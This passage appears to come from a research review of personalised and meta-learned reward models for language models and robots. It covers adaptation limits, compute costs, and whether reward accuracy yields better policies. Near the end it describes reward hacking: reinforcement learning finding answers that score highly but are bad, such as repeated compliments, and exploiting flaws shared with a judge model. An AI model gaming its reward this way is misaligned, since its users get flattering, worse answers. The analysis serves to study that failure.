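The layer can only average the user's choices and multiply the result by a fixed matrix. With a single feature that always differs by 1 between the two answers, the average choice of a user with reward weight θ is tanh(θ/2), which is 0.46 for θ = 1 and 0.96 for θ = 4. A multiplier of 2.16 gives the correct weight for the user with θ = 1, but gives 2.09 for the user with θ = 4. The model then assigns a probability of 89 percent to a choice that the second user makes 98 percent of the time.

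Sun and colleagues conclude that adaptation from binary choices is impossible even for expressive transformers, but the theorem covers only this one-layer design. In the example, the comparisons do identify θ, so a learner that takes many gradient steps on the Bradley–Terry loss would reach the correct value of 4 with enough data. A single gradient step from a weight of zero would not, because its size is also a fixed multiple of the average choice. The theorem is therefore a reason to take several steps or use several layers, not to prefer gradients to prompts. Sun and colleagues instead record how long people take to choose, since quick choices suggest strong preferences.

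In the direct comparisons from 2026, gradient steps were slightly better for predicting choices. Meta Reward Modeling beat three methods that take earlier choices or a description of the user as input, by about a point or less, and Wang and colleagues' method beat in-context models by more. In both cases, the researchers were testing their own method. Singh and colleagues did not include MAML in their comparison.

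### How much of the original problem text contains

A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 pieces. That is too many to list in a table, and a useful reward over them is very unlikely to be a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. By these measures, the 2026 systems meet both conditions in Belogolovsky and colleagues' proposal, although the space is finite.

The language-model methods avoid the planning that makes IRL hard in large environments. The reward model scores a complete answer, so learning the reward is a one-step problem, with the prompt as the state, the answer as the action, and no later states to evaluate. Even if each word is treated as a separate action, the dynamics are known and trivial, because each word is added to the end of the text. In sepsis treatment, by contrast, the patient's response to a dose is not known in advance, and the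 effects may appear hours later.

Comparisons also contain information that demonstrations lack. Hospital records, for example, show the treatment a clinician chose, but not an alternative the clinician judged to be worse. A program could treat each demonstration as preferred to some other behaviour. If that behaviour comes from the current policy, the program has to keep updating the policy, as in adversarial IRL. The inner loop needs little compute if the program instead uses a fixed collection, such as demonstrations of other tasks. However, the reward is then unreliable for behaviour unlike anything in the collection, and a policy trained on that reward may produce such behaviour.

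Using the learned reward to train a policy requires solving the planning problem again. Hejna and Sadigh trained a new policy for every task, and Lin and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for every language. Doing this for each of PRISM's 1,287 users would take a lot of computation. Generating several answers and showing the user the one with the highest personal reward takes less, but this works only for text, not for a robot that cannot undo its actions. MAML-DPO and the prompt-based method adapt the policy itself, so they avoid training a policy on a learned reward but do not produce a separate reward that could train another agent.

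### Accurate rewards and good behaviour

Cai and colleagues measured only how often the reward model predicts a user's choice between two given answers. They acknowledge that this does not show whether training a language model on the reward would improve its answers. A reward model can rank nearly every pair in a test set correctly and still give its highest score to an answer unlike any in the set, such as one that repeats the same compliment over and over. Reinforcement learning searches for high scores, so it tends to find these cases, as it did with the classifiers in the rope experiments. Cai and colleagues warn that personal rewards may be especially easy to exploit because they are learned from so few choices.

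Lin and colleagues found that, with 100 Slovak comparisons, their meta-learned reward model was more accurate than one trained on Slovak alone, but it did not lead to a clearly better policy. The policies trained on the two rewards had win rates of 77.3 and 76.2 percent, a difference well within the margin of error.

A win rate near 80 percent in their experiments does not show that the answers were good. The judge was another reward model, with the same architecture and training dataset as the reward models in the experiment, so a policy that exploited a flaw common to both would get a high score. The opponent was also weak. In one published example, the untrained small model answered a Romanian question in English, while the MAML-DPO model answered mostly in Romanian but with malformed phrases and repetition. On a French multiple-choice test, the MAML-DPO model scored 28.9 percent, compared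 with 26.6 percent before training.

The robot experiments provide the most direct evidence about behaviour, because Meta-World does not use the learned reward to check whether the window is closed. For language models, the closest equivalent is Singh and colleagues' test with 50 people, which did not use MAML. Meta Reward Modeling gained 0.7 points on PRISM, but it is unknown whether that gain would lead to answers that users noticeably prefer. Cai and colleagues left that test to future work.
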